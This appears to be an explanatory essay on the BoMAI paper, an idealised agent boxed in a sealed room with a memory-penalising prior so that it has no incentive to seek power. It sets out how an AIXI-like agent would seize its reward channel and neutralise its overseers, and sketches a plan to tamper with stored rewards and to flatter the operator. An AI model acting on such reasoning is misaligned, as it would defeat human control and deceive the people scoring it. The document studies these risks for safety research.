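# Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory: Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter's design for an agent that does not seek power

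## Why a reward-maximising agent would seek power, and what the paper proposes

In *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021) prove two things about an idealised learning agent called BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence). In the long run, it earns at least as much reward as a human mentor who sometimes takes over its choices. It also eventually has no incentive to affect anything outside the sealed room that houses it, with a probability that the designer can make as close to one as desired. Both results rest on assumptions, and nobody could run the agent because it would have to simulate the entire world and a great many alternatives to it.

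### Learning from reward

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns to choose actions that bring in more reward. At each timestep the agent takes an action, then receives an observation and a reward, here a number between 0 and 1. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, break the approach into three parts: build a reward signal that expresses how satisfied the designers are, write an algorithm that learns to maximise it, and make sure that doing the task brings more reward than anything else the agent could do. If all three parts succeed, one algorithm can take on any task that someone can score, which is the appeal of the approach. The third part fails for a sufficiently capable agent.

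To see why, it helps to have a precise picture of such an agent. A Bayesian agent starts with a large collection of world-models. Each is a complete hypothesis about the agent's surroundings: given everything that has happened so far and the next action, it returns probabilities for the next observation and reward. The agent gives every world-model ν a positive prior weight w(ν), with the weights summing to one. After a history h, Bayes' rule turns the prior into a posterior:

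w(ν | h) = w(ν) · P_ν(h) / Σ_ρ w(ρ) · P_ρ(h)

Here P_ν(h) is the probability that ν assigned to what happened, and the sum runs over all the world-models. Suppose an agent gives weight 0.9 to a model in which an action produces a reward half the time, and 0.1 to a model in which it always does. After five rewards in a row, the first model has assigned the record a probability of 1/32 and the second a probability of 1. The second model now has about 78% of the weight.

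The prior comes from algorithmic information theory, which measures the information in a single object by the length of the shortest program that produces it. This length is the object's Kolmogorov complexity, K. A very short program can print a million zeros, but a million coin flips almost certainly need a program about as long as the list of flips. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff used this idea to build a prior that gives a hypothesis a weight of roughly 2^(−K), so every extra bit of description halves the weight.

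AIXI, which Marcus Hutter set out in a 2005 book, puts these pieces together. Its world-models are all the computable hypotheses about its environment, weighted by simplicity. It then follows the policy π (a rule for choosing actions) that maximises

Σ_ν w(ν | h) · V_ν^π(h)

where V_ν^π(h) is the total reward that ν predicts for the rest of the agent's lifetime if it follows π. No computer can carry out this calculation. AIXI is useful as a limiting case, a description of what very good learning and very good planning would amount to if cost were no object.

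### How AIXI would come to seize its own reward

Suppose people give AIXI a task, and an operator types in a score after each answer. If a computer program with access to random bits could, in principle, simulate the world, then AIXI's world-models include the hypothesis that its reward depends on which key someone presses on a certain computer, because they include every computable hypothesis.

The keypress hypothesis is true. A rival such as "reward follows from the quality of the answer" fits most of the record equally well, but it loses posterior weight whenever the operator is tired, gets fooled or hits the wrong key. Cohen and colleagues therefore expect the keypress hypothesis to end up with most of the weight.

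AIXI then plans with what it has learned. Honest work might earn a reward of, say, 0.8 per timestep, with some risk that people change the job or switch the machine off. Lasting control of the keyboard would earn 1 per timestep until the end. Keeping that control means neutralising the people who could take it back. If any policy achieves this, AIXI will find it and carry it out, since it searches over all policies. It needs no earlier experience of takeovers, because a model that explains the keystrokes also predicts what would happen if something other than the operator pressed the keys.

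The keypress hypothesis is likely, but not certain, to come to dominate, and the takeover happens only if a feasible plan for it exists. The argument doesn't require malice or a malfunction, because a competent reward maximiser would hijack its reward once it could.

This is also why better scoring rules don't solve the problem. The score still has to reach the agent through some physical channel, and an agent with enough power can take over the channel. Victoria Krakovna, an AI safety researcher, keeps an annotated list of artificial optimisers that gamed their objectives. A reader could blame each entry on a careless designer, but a powerful enough agent could take over the channel even if its scoring rule were written carefully.

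Steve Omohundro made the more general claim in 2008, which Cohen and colleagues call the Instrumental Convergence Thesis. In their version, an agent with a goal is likely to pursue power, meaning a position from which it is easier to achieve arbitrary goals. AIXI is an especially bad case because its goal depends on equipment that other people control, and over a long lifetime it can nearly always gain something by making its hold on that equipment more secure. The thesis describes a tendency that allows exceptions, and BoMAI is meant to be one.

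### Do trained systems pursue reward?

The agent described so far maximises reward by definition. Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, argued in the 2022 essay *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* that one shouldn't assume the same of trained systems. When engineers train a neural network by reinforcement learning, they use reward to adjust the network's parameters, which strengthens whatever computations led to the reward. A network rewarded for tidying rooms might learn to pursue tidy rooms, or it might learn a set of habits that don't amount to a goal. The claim that it would learn to pursue reward itself needs separate evidence.

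One way to look for such evidence would be to teach a trained model that its grader rewards one thing while its users want another, and then see which it follows. If it followed the grader, it would be showing something like reward-seeking, though deferring to a grader in a test is much less than AIXI's search over every possible policy. Following the users instead would fit Turner's account, but would reveal little about models trained differently.

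The dispute affects how far the theorem applies to trained systems, but not whether it is valid. BoMAI maximises reward by definition, because its rule for acting is an explicit maximisation, with no training process in which another goal could form. If engineers trained a large network in a sealed room, with rewards that stop when the door opens, the network could still develop a preference about the outside world. In that case the proof would not cover the network, and the closed door would not remove the preference. But the more a trained system does pursue reward, the better the paper's reasoning about incentives applies to it.

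### The sealed room

BoMAI is still a reward maximiser, but over a much shorter horizon than AIXI. Its lifetime divides into episodes of m timesteps each, and it runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator, who reads its text output on a screen, types observations back and enters rewards. The room has one door. If someone presses the button to open it, the computer first closes out the episode, filling in a reward of 0 for every remaining timestep, and only then does the door open. From this arrangement Cohen and colleagues draw a four-step intuition:

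1. BoMAI chooses its actions only to maximise the reward of the current episode.
2. Those actions cannot affect the outside world until the operator leaves the room, and that ends the episode.
3. By then, every reward for the episode is already in.
4. So affecting the outside world in any particular way is no help in getting the reward that BoMAI is after.

The fourth step is what the paper means by "unambitious". If BoMAI tried AIXI's plan, it might persuade the operator to leave and build a device that enters the top score forever. But the device would enter those scores in later episodes, which don't affect how BoMAI chooses its actions in the current one, and if the operator left early, BoMAI would lose any reward it could still have received.

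BoMAI is unambitious in a narrower sense than the word may suggest. It still has every incentive to influence events inside the room, including the operator's opinion of its answers. The operator is there because some tasks, such as proposing a research agenda, have no automatic scorer and need a person to score them, not to act as a safeguard.

The four steps are also not enough to establish how the agent will behave, because they describe the world as it is, whereas BoMAI acts on a model of it. Unlike AIXI, which averages over all of its world-models, BoMAI plans with only the most probable one. It has to learn that model from experience, partly through episodes in which the mentor chooses the actions. The prior penalises memory use to favour models in which outside events do not affect the current episode's reward.

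### From forum draft to journal article

The room was part of the design from the beginning. The prior went through several versions.

In early 2019 Cohen posted a draft, *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety researchers, and offered prize money for good criticism before academic publication. Eight comments won a total of $365. The draft needed four assumptions, and its prior penalised computing time by giving less weight to world-models with a bigger budget of computation steps per episode. The setup also included an "amnesia antechamber", where the departing operator could lose all memory of the episode.

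A revised version appeared on the preprint server arXiv in May 2019. After the commenter Paul Christiano pointed out that the first prior behaved strangely before the limit, Cohen replaced description length with the number of internal states in the Turing machine, the idealised computer that generates a world-model's predictions. The revision also called the agent "unambitious" instead of "benign" because, according to Cohen's notes, the proofs had established only that it was unambitious.

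The next version changed more. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter's *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* appeared on 3 April 2020 in the proceedings of AAAI, a large AI conference. Its prior penalised memory instead of time. It dropped the amnesia chamber and two of the older assumptions, and its argument for unambitiousness relied on a new assumption about memory requirements.

The journal version followed in 2021, in the *IEEE Journal on Selected Areas in Information Theory*. Its most substantial addition is a complete prior. The conference text made a world-model's weight proportional to β^ℓ, where ℓ is the number of memory cells available within an episode and β is a number between 0 and 1. It left open how the weight depends on the particular Turing machine. Cohen and colleagues merely required there that the prior have finite entropy, meaning that the agent starts with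 a finite amount of uncertainty; the proof that BoMAI consults its mentor less and less depends on this. The journal version fills in the formula:

w ∝ β^(ℓ + log₂ S) / (S² · N_S)

S is the machine's number of states, and N_S is the number of machines with that many states. The May 2019 version also counted states. The proof of finite entropy is new relative to the conference paper and depends on the small term log₂ S.

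Without that term, all the machines with S states would together get a weight of about 1/S². The information needed to single out one of them, log N_S, grows at least in proportion to S. Their contribution to the entropy includes the product of the two, which is at least of order 1/S, and these terms add up to infinity. The extra factor β^(log₂ S) equals S^(log₂ β), a negative power of S, which shrinks the terms enough for the sum to converge.

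There is a slip in the published argument, though a harmless one. Cohen and colleagues take N_S to grow exponentially in S, while the May 2019 version had counted (c₁S)^(c₂S) machines, with constants c₁ and c₂, which is the right form and grows somewhat faster. The correction multiplies the terms by something like log S, and the sum stays finite. (Readers of the journal version may also notice that its table of notation still describes this part of the prior as unspecified. That is a leftover from the conference text.)

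Cohen and colleagues derive a memory-based measure of complexity from a simplified form of the same prior, which they had no room to include in the conference paper. The measure uses the probability that a Turing machine drawn from this simplified prior and fed random bits will produce output that begins with a given string. The string's complexity is the logarithm of one over that probability, so a string is simple if machines with little memory print it often. They define the measure and leave its theory for later work.

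The journal version moves the proofs of all five theorems from the conference paper's appendices into the main text and leaves three supporting lemmas at the back. In the conference paper, the result about matching the mentor covers only the policy BoMAI follows when it acts for itself. The journal version extends this result to BoMAI's behaviour as a whole, including mentor-led episodes.

The journal version describes two variants of BoMAI, both meant to produce answers that are correct as well as convincing. Both ideas had come up in the 2019 forum discussion, but the conference paper has no section on either. One is a boxed form of AI debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018. In ordinary AI debate, two agents argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge, and either agent could gain by seizing enough power to settle the verdict. In the boxed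 version, both debaters and the judge share the sealed room, and both debaters lose if the door opens early.

The other variant does not use reward. At the end of each episode, the operator reads a description of an event and states how likely it seems. The agent tries to make these forecasts accurate, as measured by a logarithmic score. It predicts how the events will turn out assuming that its own actions do not affect the record of outcomes, so it has no motive to manipulate that record. This variant still needs the room, because outside it the agent would have a reason to gain power and replace the operator with a better forecaster.

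## How the agent learns from a human mentor

BoMAI has to learn how its room works and what its operator rewards. Cohen and colleagues set out each episode as follows:

1. The agent updates its posterior on everything that has happened so far and picks out the most probable world-model.
2. It calculates how much it would expect to learn if the mentor ran the coming episode, and turns the answer into a probability p.
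3. With probability p the episode is exploratory, and the mentor chooses every action in it.
4. Otherwise BoMAI follows the policy that has the highest expected reward for this episode, according to the model from step 1.

The operator enters the rewards whether the agent or the mentor chooses the actions. In an exploratory episode, the agent asks the mentor for each action, so it doesn't have to imitate the mentor. It still keeps a second set of hypotheses, about which policy the mentor follows. It updates these only after episodes that the mentor has run, while it updates its world-models after every episode.

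The calculation in step 2 uses all the world-models, weighted by their posterior probabilities. A single model cannot represent the agent's uncertainty about which model is correct, and the agent needs to measure that uncertainty to work out when help is worth having.

### Expected information gain

That measure covers pairs (ν, π), where ν is a world-model and π is a policy that the mentor might be following. The weight of a pair is the product of the two posterior weights. Suppose the mentor ran the episode and the agent then updated its weights from w_old to w_new. The information gained is

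Σ w_new(ν, π) · log( w_new(ν, π) / w_old(ν, π) )

where the sum runs over all pairs. This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero if the weights stay where they were, and positive if they move. The agent can't know beforehand how the episode will go, so it averages over all the ways it might go, using its current beliefs about how likely each one is. The average is the expected information gain, IG, and the exploration rule is

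p = min(1, η · IG)

where η is a positive constant that the designer picks. A larger η means more calls on the mentor.

Suppose one exploratory episode would reveal which of two hypotheses is true. At even odds, the true hypothesis's weight would rise from 0.5 to 1 whichever it is, so IG is log 2, or 0.693 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). At odds of 99 to 1, there is a 99% chance that the more likely hypothesis is true, for a gain of 0.010 nats, and a 1% chance that the other is true, for a gain of 4.605 nats. The weighted average gives an IG of 0.056 nats. With η = 1, the mentor would run the episode with probability 69% in the first case and 5.6% in the second.

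IG counts only what the mentor would reveal. If two hypotheses differ only about a command that the mentor never types, an exploratory episode can't separate them, so their disagreement adds nothing to IG, even if the agent considers them equally likely. An erratic mentor doesn't keep the agent asking forever either. If the mentor chooses by tossing a coin, the agent will never predict the choices, but once it is confident that they come from a coin, further tosses hardly change the weights it gives its hypotheses.

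### Why a human does the exploring

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, had already designed an agent called Inq (Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner) that explores more when it expects to learn more. Inq has no mentor and chooses its own exploratory actions. At each timestep it considers "expeditions" of every length m, where an m-step expedition is the m-step plan with the highest expected information gain. The probability of taking an expedition's next step depends on that gain and is capped at 1/(m²(m+1)), which makes long expeditions rare. Inq decides again at every step, so it has to choose an m-step expedition m separate times to finish it. If it committed to long expeditions in advance, its expected reward would collapse repeatedly.

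A simpler scheme is to explore at random on a fixed schedule, say with probability 1/t at timestep t. This can fail in a general environment, since some feature may appear so rarely that an agent following the schedule would nearly always miss it. Under the information-based rule, the agent keeps exploring as long as it expects to learn from doing so.

Inq's expected reward provably approaches the best achievable in every computable environment, with probability 1, as long as its horizon is bounded (it doesn't become more and more far-sighted as it ages). Nobody had known whether any agent could do this. But "the best achievable" means the best from the agent's current situation. Cohen and colleagues point out that an agent could destroy itself on the first timestep, receive 0 reward ever after, and still meet the standard, because by then no policy could do better.

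A year later the same three researchers showed that something like this is the normal outcome. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, assume that no course of action in the real environment brings near-maximal reward forever. If an agent tries some course of action n times and then never again, its record can't rule out a computable environment that matches the real one up to that point but gives maximal reward forever after try n + 1. An agent with a guarantee for every computable environment has to do well in this one too, so it can't stop after any number of tries and must keep trying every course of action.

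If one of those things has at least a 1% chance of destroying the agent each time, its chance of surviving 500 tries is below 0.7%, and the figure goes to zero as the tries go on. The agent escapes only if destroying itself stops being possible, which for an advanced agent in the real world would mean a large loss of ability. This is the "incapacitated" of the title. (One of the authors recalls wondering as a child whether a jump from high enough would let him fly. He never tested it, and so gave up on asymptotic optimality early.)

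In the forum discussion of *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, a commenter asked why BoMAI needs a human to explore for it. Cohen answered that under the cleverer exploration rules considered so far, the agent would have to try killing everyone, in case that turned out to be a "weird cheat code".

BoMAI therefore decides when to explore much as Inq does, but lets a human mentor choose the exploratory actions. It also counts what it would learn about the mentor, and it explores for whole episodes instead of deciding at every step. Relying on the mentor weakens the guarantee, since BoMAI is proven only to do as well as the mentor. If the best strategy depends on an action that the mentor never takes, Inq would eventually find that strategy, but BoMAI might not.

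Exploration is as safe as the mentor is. This does not guarantee safety in the episodes that BoMAI runs itself, when it acts on a model that may be wrong about things nobody has tried. One could instead let the agent explore and have a human veto anything dangerous. In the curiosity paper, Cohen and colleagues say they would prefer this if the human could reliably spot the danger. They doubt that a human could, since a person may avoid a disastrous sequence of actions only because it is complicated and unfamiliar, and might not recognise the danger on seeing it.

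They also tested the idea in a small experiment with Mentee, a relative of BoMAI that defers to a mentor in the same way but plans beyond a single episode. The test world was a 10-by-10 grid in which each cell had a 20% chance of containing a trap, and an agent that fell into a trap lost 30 points per step forever. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee earned more than the mentor, Inq and two other self-exploring agents, while deferring in about 7% of its steps. The comparison with the self-exploring agents is more informative, because a mentor that moves at random is easy to beat. Those agents kept exploring until they fell into traps.

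### How often BoMAI needs the mentor

An agent that always defers to its mentor trivially matches the mentor's performance. BoMAI's guarantee is interesting because the agent defers less and less, which Cohen and colleagues prove in the first of their four theorems about its performance. All four depend on the Prior Support Assumption, which is that the agent's hypotheses include the true environment and the mentor's true policy from the start, with prior weights above zero.

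**Theorem 1 (Limited Exploration).** Let p_i be the exploration probability in episode i. Then the expected value of Σ p_i² is at most

η · Ent(w) / ( w(mentor policy) · w(true environment) )

which is finite. Ent(w) is the entropy of the prior, the amount of uncertainty that the agent starts with.

The proof limits how much BoMAI explores by using the fact that it has a limited amount to learn. BoMAI explores with probability p and expects to gain information IG if it does, so its expected gain from the episode is at least p · IG. Since p is never more than η · IG, p² is never more than η times the expected gain. Over a lifetime, the expected gains can't add up to more than the agent's initial uncertainty, Ent(w), so the expected sum of the p² is at most η · Ent(w). This expectation is under the agent's own beliefs, which average over all its hypotheses. Because the truth is one of those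 hypotheses, dividing the cap by the truth's prior weight gives a cap that holds in the real world.

This works only if the budget is finite. Suppose the agent were uncertain only about the exact odds of a lever, which could be any number between 0 and 1, and only the mentor ever pulled it. In a similar example in the curiosity paper, the expected gain from another pull shrinks in proportion to 1/n after n pulls. The exploration probability would then fall roughly as 1/√i, and the sum of its squares would grow without limit, though slowly, because pinning down a real number exactly takes an unlimited amount of information. BoMAI avoids this problem because its list of hypotheses is countable and its prior has finite entropy.

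A finite bound can still be enormous. Suppose η is 1, the entropy is 5 nats, and the prior gives the mentor's policy a weight of 1/2 and the true environment a weight of 1/100. The bound is then 1,000. Each episode with an exploration probability of 10% or more uses up at least 0.01 of that, so the expected number of such episodes is at most 100,000. These weights are very generous. If the true environment starts with a weight of 2^(−1000), which is still optimistic for an exact model of the world, the bound exceeds 10^300.

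The theorem implies that the share of episodes the mentor runs goes to zero, but not that the agent ever stops calling on the mentor. If p_i were 1/i, the squares would add up to about 1.64, which is finite, but the probabilities themselves would add up to infinity. The agent would call on the mentor about 10 times in the first 10,000 episodes and about 14 times in the first million, and the calls would never end. Even p_i = 1/i^0.6 satisfies the theorem, with about 100 calls in the first 10,000 episodes and more than 600 in the first million.

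Cohen and colleagues suggest that many copies of BoMAI could share one mentor. They also suggest that people could dismiss the mentor once they were happy with the agent's performance, though the agent would then no longer be guaranteed to keep improving.

### From accurate predictions to mentor-level reward

BoMAI's performance guarantee comes from showing that its predictions become accurate both when the mentor acts and when BoMAI follows its own plan.

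**Theorem 2 (On-Human-Policy Optimal Prediction).** With probability 1, the most probable world-model's predictions about what would happen in a mentor-led episode converge to the true probabilities.

The argument starts from the fact that the posterior weight of the truth, meaning the true environment paired with the mentor's true policy, almost surely never sinks towards zero. It stays above some positive floor, z. Suppose that the most probable world-model is wrong by at least ε about the probability of some course that a mentor-led episode could take. The agent must think that this course has at least a z · ε chance of happening. If it did happen, the weight of either the true model or the favoured one would have to shift by a definite amount. So the agent expects to learn something, and Cohen and colleagues work out how much at a minimum:

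IG ≥ ½ · z³ · ε · (1 − √(1 − ε))²

As long as the error lasts, the exploration probability stays above a fixed positive level. Theorem 1 implies that this probability goes to zero, so the error must also go to zero.

The inequality is very loose at any finite time. With z = 0.01 and η = 1, an error of ten percentage points guarantees an exploration probability of only about one in eight billion. The actual probability could be far higher, but nobody can tell, because z depends on the truth. Cohen and colleagues note that the agent cannot determine how its expected information gain limits its prediction error. An agent that has almost stopped calling its mentor may therefore still make sizeable errors in predicting the results of the mentor's actions.

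**Theorem 3 (On-Star-Policy Optimal Prediction).** The same convergence holds for BoMAI's predictions about its own reward-maximising policy, which the paper writes as π*.

This is the easier of the two, because BoMAI constantly sees the results of its own actions, and a model that keeps getting them wrong loses weight. The proof uses Hutter's 2009 result that, if the truth has a positive prior weight, the predictions of the most probable hypothesis converge to the truth for any sequence of data. This result covers all of BoMAI's behaviour, including mentor-led episodes. Once the exploration probability is below one half, BoMAI follows π* most of the time, so the error about π* is at most twice the overall error.

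**Theorem 4 (Human-Level Intelligence).** Let V_B be the true expected reward for the coming episode if BoMAI acts as designed, and let V_M be the true expected reward if the mentor takes over. With probability 1, the lower limit of V_B − V_M is at least 0, so any shortfall eventually stays below any given positive amount, however small.

BoMAI picks the policy with the highest predicted reward, so the prediction for its own plan is at least as high as the prediction for the mentor. If both predictions are within 0.1 of the truth, its plan can earn at most 0.2 less than the mentor would. This possible shortfall shrinks as the errors shrink, and the occasional mentor-led episodes can't bring the average below the mentor's level.

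The comparison begins from the history BoMAI has actually produced, as it does for Inq. If BoMAI made the operator permanently resentful in episode 3, the theorem would compare it with a mentor facing the same resentful operator. The theorem doesn't guarantee that BoMAI will do as well as a mentor who had been in charge from the beginning.

### What the agent has to have on its list

The Prior Support Assumption requires only a weight above zero, but the true environment itself has to be on the list, not just a good approximation. What the operator types may depend on anything the operator knows, including events outside the room between episodes, so an exact model of the operator's replies has to include the rest of the world. The true mentor policy must be included too, and it is a rule for what a particular human would do after every possible history. The only obvious way to be sure of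 including both is to include nearly everything, and Cohen and colleagues give the set of all computable functions as an example.

Nobody could run BoMAI, because it would have to simulate the world and rival versions of it, then plan by comparing all possible policies for the episode. With just two possible actions and 100 timesteps, there are about 10^30 action sequences, and BoMAI has far more than two actions because each one is a string of text. Cohen and colleagues compare their design to minimax, the exhaustive method for playing games like chess. Minimax is also impractical, but it came before programs such as AlphaZero, which play superbly using approximations.

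Approximating BoMAI would mean giving up the assumption that one of the agent's world-models is correct, and the exploration rule could then fail without warning. Suppose an agent has only two world-models and both are wrong. As evidence comes in, it may become certain of the one that fits slightly better. Its expected information gain then falls to zero and it stops asking the mentor, even though its predictions are still off. The rule responds to the agent's uncertainty among its hypotheses, so it cannot detect an error they all share.

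Even when the true model is on the list, it may take a very long time to gain the most weight. If a cruder model starts with 2^1000 times the weight, and the true model gains on it by a hundredth of a bit per episode, the true model needs 100,000 episodes to catch up. The researcher Wei Dai raised a version of this problem in the discussion of *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, whose prior penalised slow models. Cohen accepted that the agent might take very long to favour the true environment, but expected it to work well in the meantime with the best approximations available. His guess about the agent's usefulness seems reasonable, but the theorems don't cover it.

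"Human-level" also has a narrow meaning here. Cohen and colleagues prove that BoMAI matches one mentor's expected reward, so if the mentor is a novice at chess, the guarantee is only for novice-level chess. They use the term because Theorem 4 holds whatever task the rewards measure, and on that basis they say BoMAI could count as an artificial general intelligence.

They expect far more than this, though they call it speculation. BoMAI would draw every available conclusion from its observations, which no human comes close to doing, so they think its performance would be vastly superhuman. For instance, given enough relevant data from the operator, it could learn to predict the effects of cancer treatments and propose groundbreaking research, even if its mentor was bad at the subject. The theorems are consistent with this but don't prove it.

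In the 2019 discussion, Christiano questioned whether the agent would be impressive given how much computation it uses. Christiano argued that an agent that searches through 2^m plans should be compared with a group of 2^m humans, who could do the same search and would probably find a smarter approach. Cohen replied that a practical version would replace the exhaustive search with a more efficient one. That may well be true, but this version would be a different algorithm, so someone would have to check whether the proofs still applied.

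## How the sealed room and the memory penalty remove the motive to seek power

BoMAI's performance guarantees hold wherever its computer is, under any finite-entropy prior that gives the true world-model some weight. But the guarantee that it will eventually have no motive to seek power outside the room depends on the room being sealed and on a prior that penalizes world-models for using memory.

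### The room

BoMAI loses any reward it could have earned in the rest of an episode if someone leaves early, because the computer fills in zeros for the remaining timesteps before the door opens. Suppose an episode has 100 timesteps and someone presses the door button with 90 of them left. An agent that had been earning 0.8 per timestep ends that episode with 8 points instead of 80. The door locks again when an operator starts the next episode. A time limit keeps any episode from lasting forever.

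The argument needs a room that lets no information out while the door is shut, and Cohen and colleagues sketch one. The operator sits in a glass box surrounded by a near-vacuum, a concrete box, a second near-vacuum, a second concrete box and, on the outside, a Faraday cage (a metal enclosure that blocks radio waves). The computer is in the inner concrete wall, where the operator can see the screen but can't touch the hardware, and the operator types by blocking laser beams. If the pressure rises in either vacuum, the apparatus erases the computer's memory and blows itself up. Cohen and colleagues estimate that the cost is well within the budget of a nation or a large company.

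### The causal diagram

In a causal diagram, an arrow from A to B means that A directly influences B. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) use such diagrams to work out what an agent has a reason to influence. In one of their examples, a system that recommends posts and earns reward for clicks may have an incentive to change the user's opinions, because the posts affect the opinions and the opinions affect the clicks. They prove that an agent can have an incentive to control a variable only if a chain of arrows runs from the agent's decision, through that variable, to its reward. The proof is for a single decision, which suits BoMAI because it picks a policy for the whole episode at the start.

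In BoMAI's diagram, an action affects the state of the room, which includes the operator, and the state of the room affects the observations and rewards. The room and the outside world affect each other only between episodes. An action in episode 5 can therefore affect the outside world, which can in turn affect the room, but not before episode 6. This means the action cannot affect the rewards of episode 5 through the outside world, and those are the only rewards BoMAI is trying to raise during that episode.

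The outside world still affects the rewards of episode 5, since an operator who slept well the night before may score more generously. In *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019), an agent has an "intervention incentive" on anything it would benefit from controlling, even if its actions can't affect it. BoMAI would benefit from controlling how well the operator had slept. But Cohen and colleagues claim that BoMAI has no *actionable* intervention incentive on the outside world, because it can't change what happened before the episode, and anything it can change outside the room happens too late to affect the episode's rewards.

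Everitt and colleagues point out that an agent can also have large effects on things it has no incentive to control. The operator might leave the room with a drug design or a new political conviction, and either could change the world. The diagram implies only that BoMAI gains nothing in the current episode by steering such changes.

### Two models that fit the same record

The argument so far is about the real room, but BoMAI plans with a learned model of it. BoMAI never observes the outside world directly, though a sufficiently advanced agent would infer that it exists. Cohen and colleagues conclude more generally that an agent won't necessarily behave well just because the causal diagram of its situation is reassuring.

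The trouble comes from how the computer keeps its records. By the time the door opens, the operator has entered every reward for the episode, but the computer stores those rewards in memory, and someone could alter the memory later. The agent could therefore entertain two models:

- In the typed-reward model, the reward is the number that the operator enters.
- In the stored-reward model, the reward is the number that the computer's memory later holds.

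If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, the two numbers have always been the same. Both models can then fit the record perfectly and keep predicting perfectly as long as BoMAI does ordinary work, but their predictions differ for plans that nobody has tried.

Suppose BoMAI could spend 10 timesteps persuading the operator to leave and set off a process that rewrites all 100 stored rewards to 1. Ordinary work earns 80 points under either model. Under the typed-reward model, the plan earns 8. Suppose also that the plan has a 90% chance of working and otherwise leaves the 8 points in place. Under the stored-reward model, it then earns 90.8 points on average. BoMAI would choose the plan if the stored-reward model were its most probable one, and reject it if the typed-reward model were.

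BoMAI can't test which model is right by trying the plan, because it learns from the stored record. If the plan worked, the altered record would support the stored-reward model. The safety proof assumes that nobody has tampered with the computer, and the prior has to lead BoMAI to favor the typed-reward model without that test.

### A machine with two kinds of memory

Cohen and colleagues get this preference from the way they define a world-model. Each one is a Turing machine, which works by reading and writing symbols on tapes according to a finite table of rules. Theirs has five tapes:

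- an action tape, from which it reads BoMAI's actions in order;
- a noise tape, which supplies random bits;
- an output tape, on which it writes observations and rewards in binary;
- a bounded work tape of ℓ cells, each holding one bit;
- an unbounded work tape.

Whenever the machine moves on to the next action, a fixed code translates what it has written since the previous action into an observation and a reward. The output varies with the random bits, and the model's probability for an outcome is the probability that the machine writes it when those bits come from fair coin flips.

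The machine alternates between two phases. In the episode phase, it reads actions and writes output but can't move along the unbounded tape, so its working memory is essentially the ℓ cells and its internal state. After m actions, it enters the inter-episode phase, where it can use the unbounded tape with no time limit but can't write output. A new episode starts when it reads the next action.

Because the room is sealed, a correct model can simulate the room and the outside world at different times. Before an episode, it copies what matters about the room, including the operator's state, onto the bounded tape. During the episode, it updates only the room and leaves the outside world frozen on the unbounded tape. Afterwards, it computes what happened outside during the episode and what the operator did on leaving. The delay doesn't change the results, because nothing passed through the walls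 during the episode.

Cohen and colleagues argue in the conference paper that a room can be in only finitely many configurations, so the bounded tape is enough to model it. The unbounded tape has space for the rest of the world, which an exact model has to include.

The stored-reward model can't postpone the same computation. It has to write the rewards for episode 5 during the episode phase, and those rewards depend on what people outside will later do to the computer. So it must first use the bounded tape to compute how the outside world will respond to BoMAI's actions.

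### What the memory penalty does

The prior gives less weight to machines that use this extra memory. A machine's space is ℓ + log₂ S, where S is its number of internal states, and each extra unit of space multiplies the machine's weight by β.

Suppose two models have equal S, but one needs 30 more cells than the other. At β = 1/2, the model that needs more cells starts with 2^(−30) times the other's weight, so the odds against it are about a billion to one. If the two always make the same predictions about what actually happens, Bayes' rule multiplies both weights by the same factor every time. The odds then never change, and the prior alone determines which model has more weight.

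When the models have different S, the rest of the prior's formula matters too. Suppose the model that uses more memory has a simpler table of rules, which gives it an advantage of 2^200 before the space penalty. If it needs 30 more units of space, the penalty at β = 1/2 is only 2^(−30), so it keeps most of that advantage. At β = 1/1024, each extra unit divides its prior by 2^10, so the penalty is 2^(−300) and the model that uses less memory starts ahead by a factor of 2^100. A small enough β overcomes any fixed advantage of this kind.

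The log₂ S term, which also helps to keep the prior's entropy finite, prevents a machine from avoiding the memory penalty by storing information in its internal state instead of on its bounded tape. Doubling the number of states is equivalent to adding one cell of memory. A machine could do without the tape by having a separate state for every possible combination of tape content and position. For a 30-cell tape, that would multiply the number of states by 30 · 2^30, or about 32 billion.

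In the conference paper, Cohen and colleagues counted only ℓ as space, so a stored-reward model could have kept its simulation of the outside world in its states and used a tape as short as any competing model's. Any finite-entropy prior has to give machines with enormous numbers of states little total weight, but this penalty doesn't grow as β shrinks, and the safety proof depends on a penalty that does. Under the journal version's definition, moving the 30 cells into the states saves 30 units of space but adds about 35.

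### What the penalty costs

The same penalty applies to accurate models of the room. Suppose the true model needs 100 more cells than a crude one with the same S, and its better predictions double the odds in its favour each episode, a gain of one bit of evidence. At β = 1/2 the true model starts 100 bits behind, so it takes about 100 episodes to overtake the crude one. At β = 1/1024 it starts 1,000 bits behind and takes about 1,000 episodes.

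Until then, BoMAI plans with the crude model or another incorrect model. Reducing β therefore makes the eventual result more certain but may delay it.

### What counts as a benign world-model

To prove anything, Cohen and colleagues need a definition that separates the typed-reward model from the stored-reward model. The definition "a model whose rewards don't depend on outside events" would fit both, because a model's output is just a string of bits from a machine, and no real event outside the room causes it. Their definition therefore has to connect the output to the world, which it does in three steps.

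A *real-world feature* is a quantity between 0 and 1 that depends on the state of the world, such as the reward the operator has entered since BoMAI's last action. It must have a value at some point between any two consecutive actions. A world-model *models* a feature if, for every sequence of actions and at every timestep, the model's rewards have the same probabilities as the feature has in the real world. Maximising reward in the model is then the same as maximising the feature in reality. A world-model is *benign* if it models some feature whose value in an episode is not caused, directly or indirectly, by events outside the room that result from that episode's actions.

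The typed-reward model is benign because BoMAI's actions can affect what the operator types only through events in the room. The stored-reward model is non-benign because actions in the room can lead to outside events that change the memory. A model whose rewards correspond to nothing recognisable in the world is also non-benign. A benign model may still predict very high reward for flattering the operator, since flattery works inside the room.

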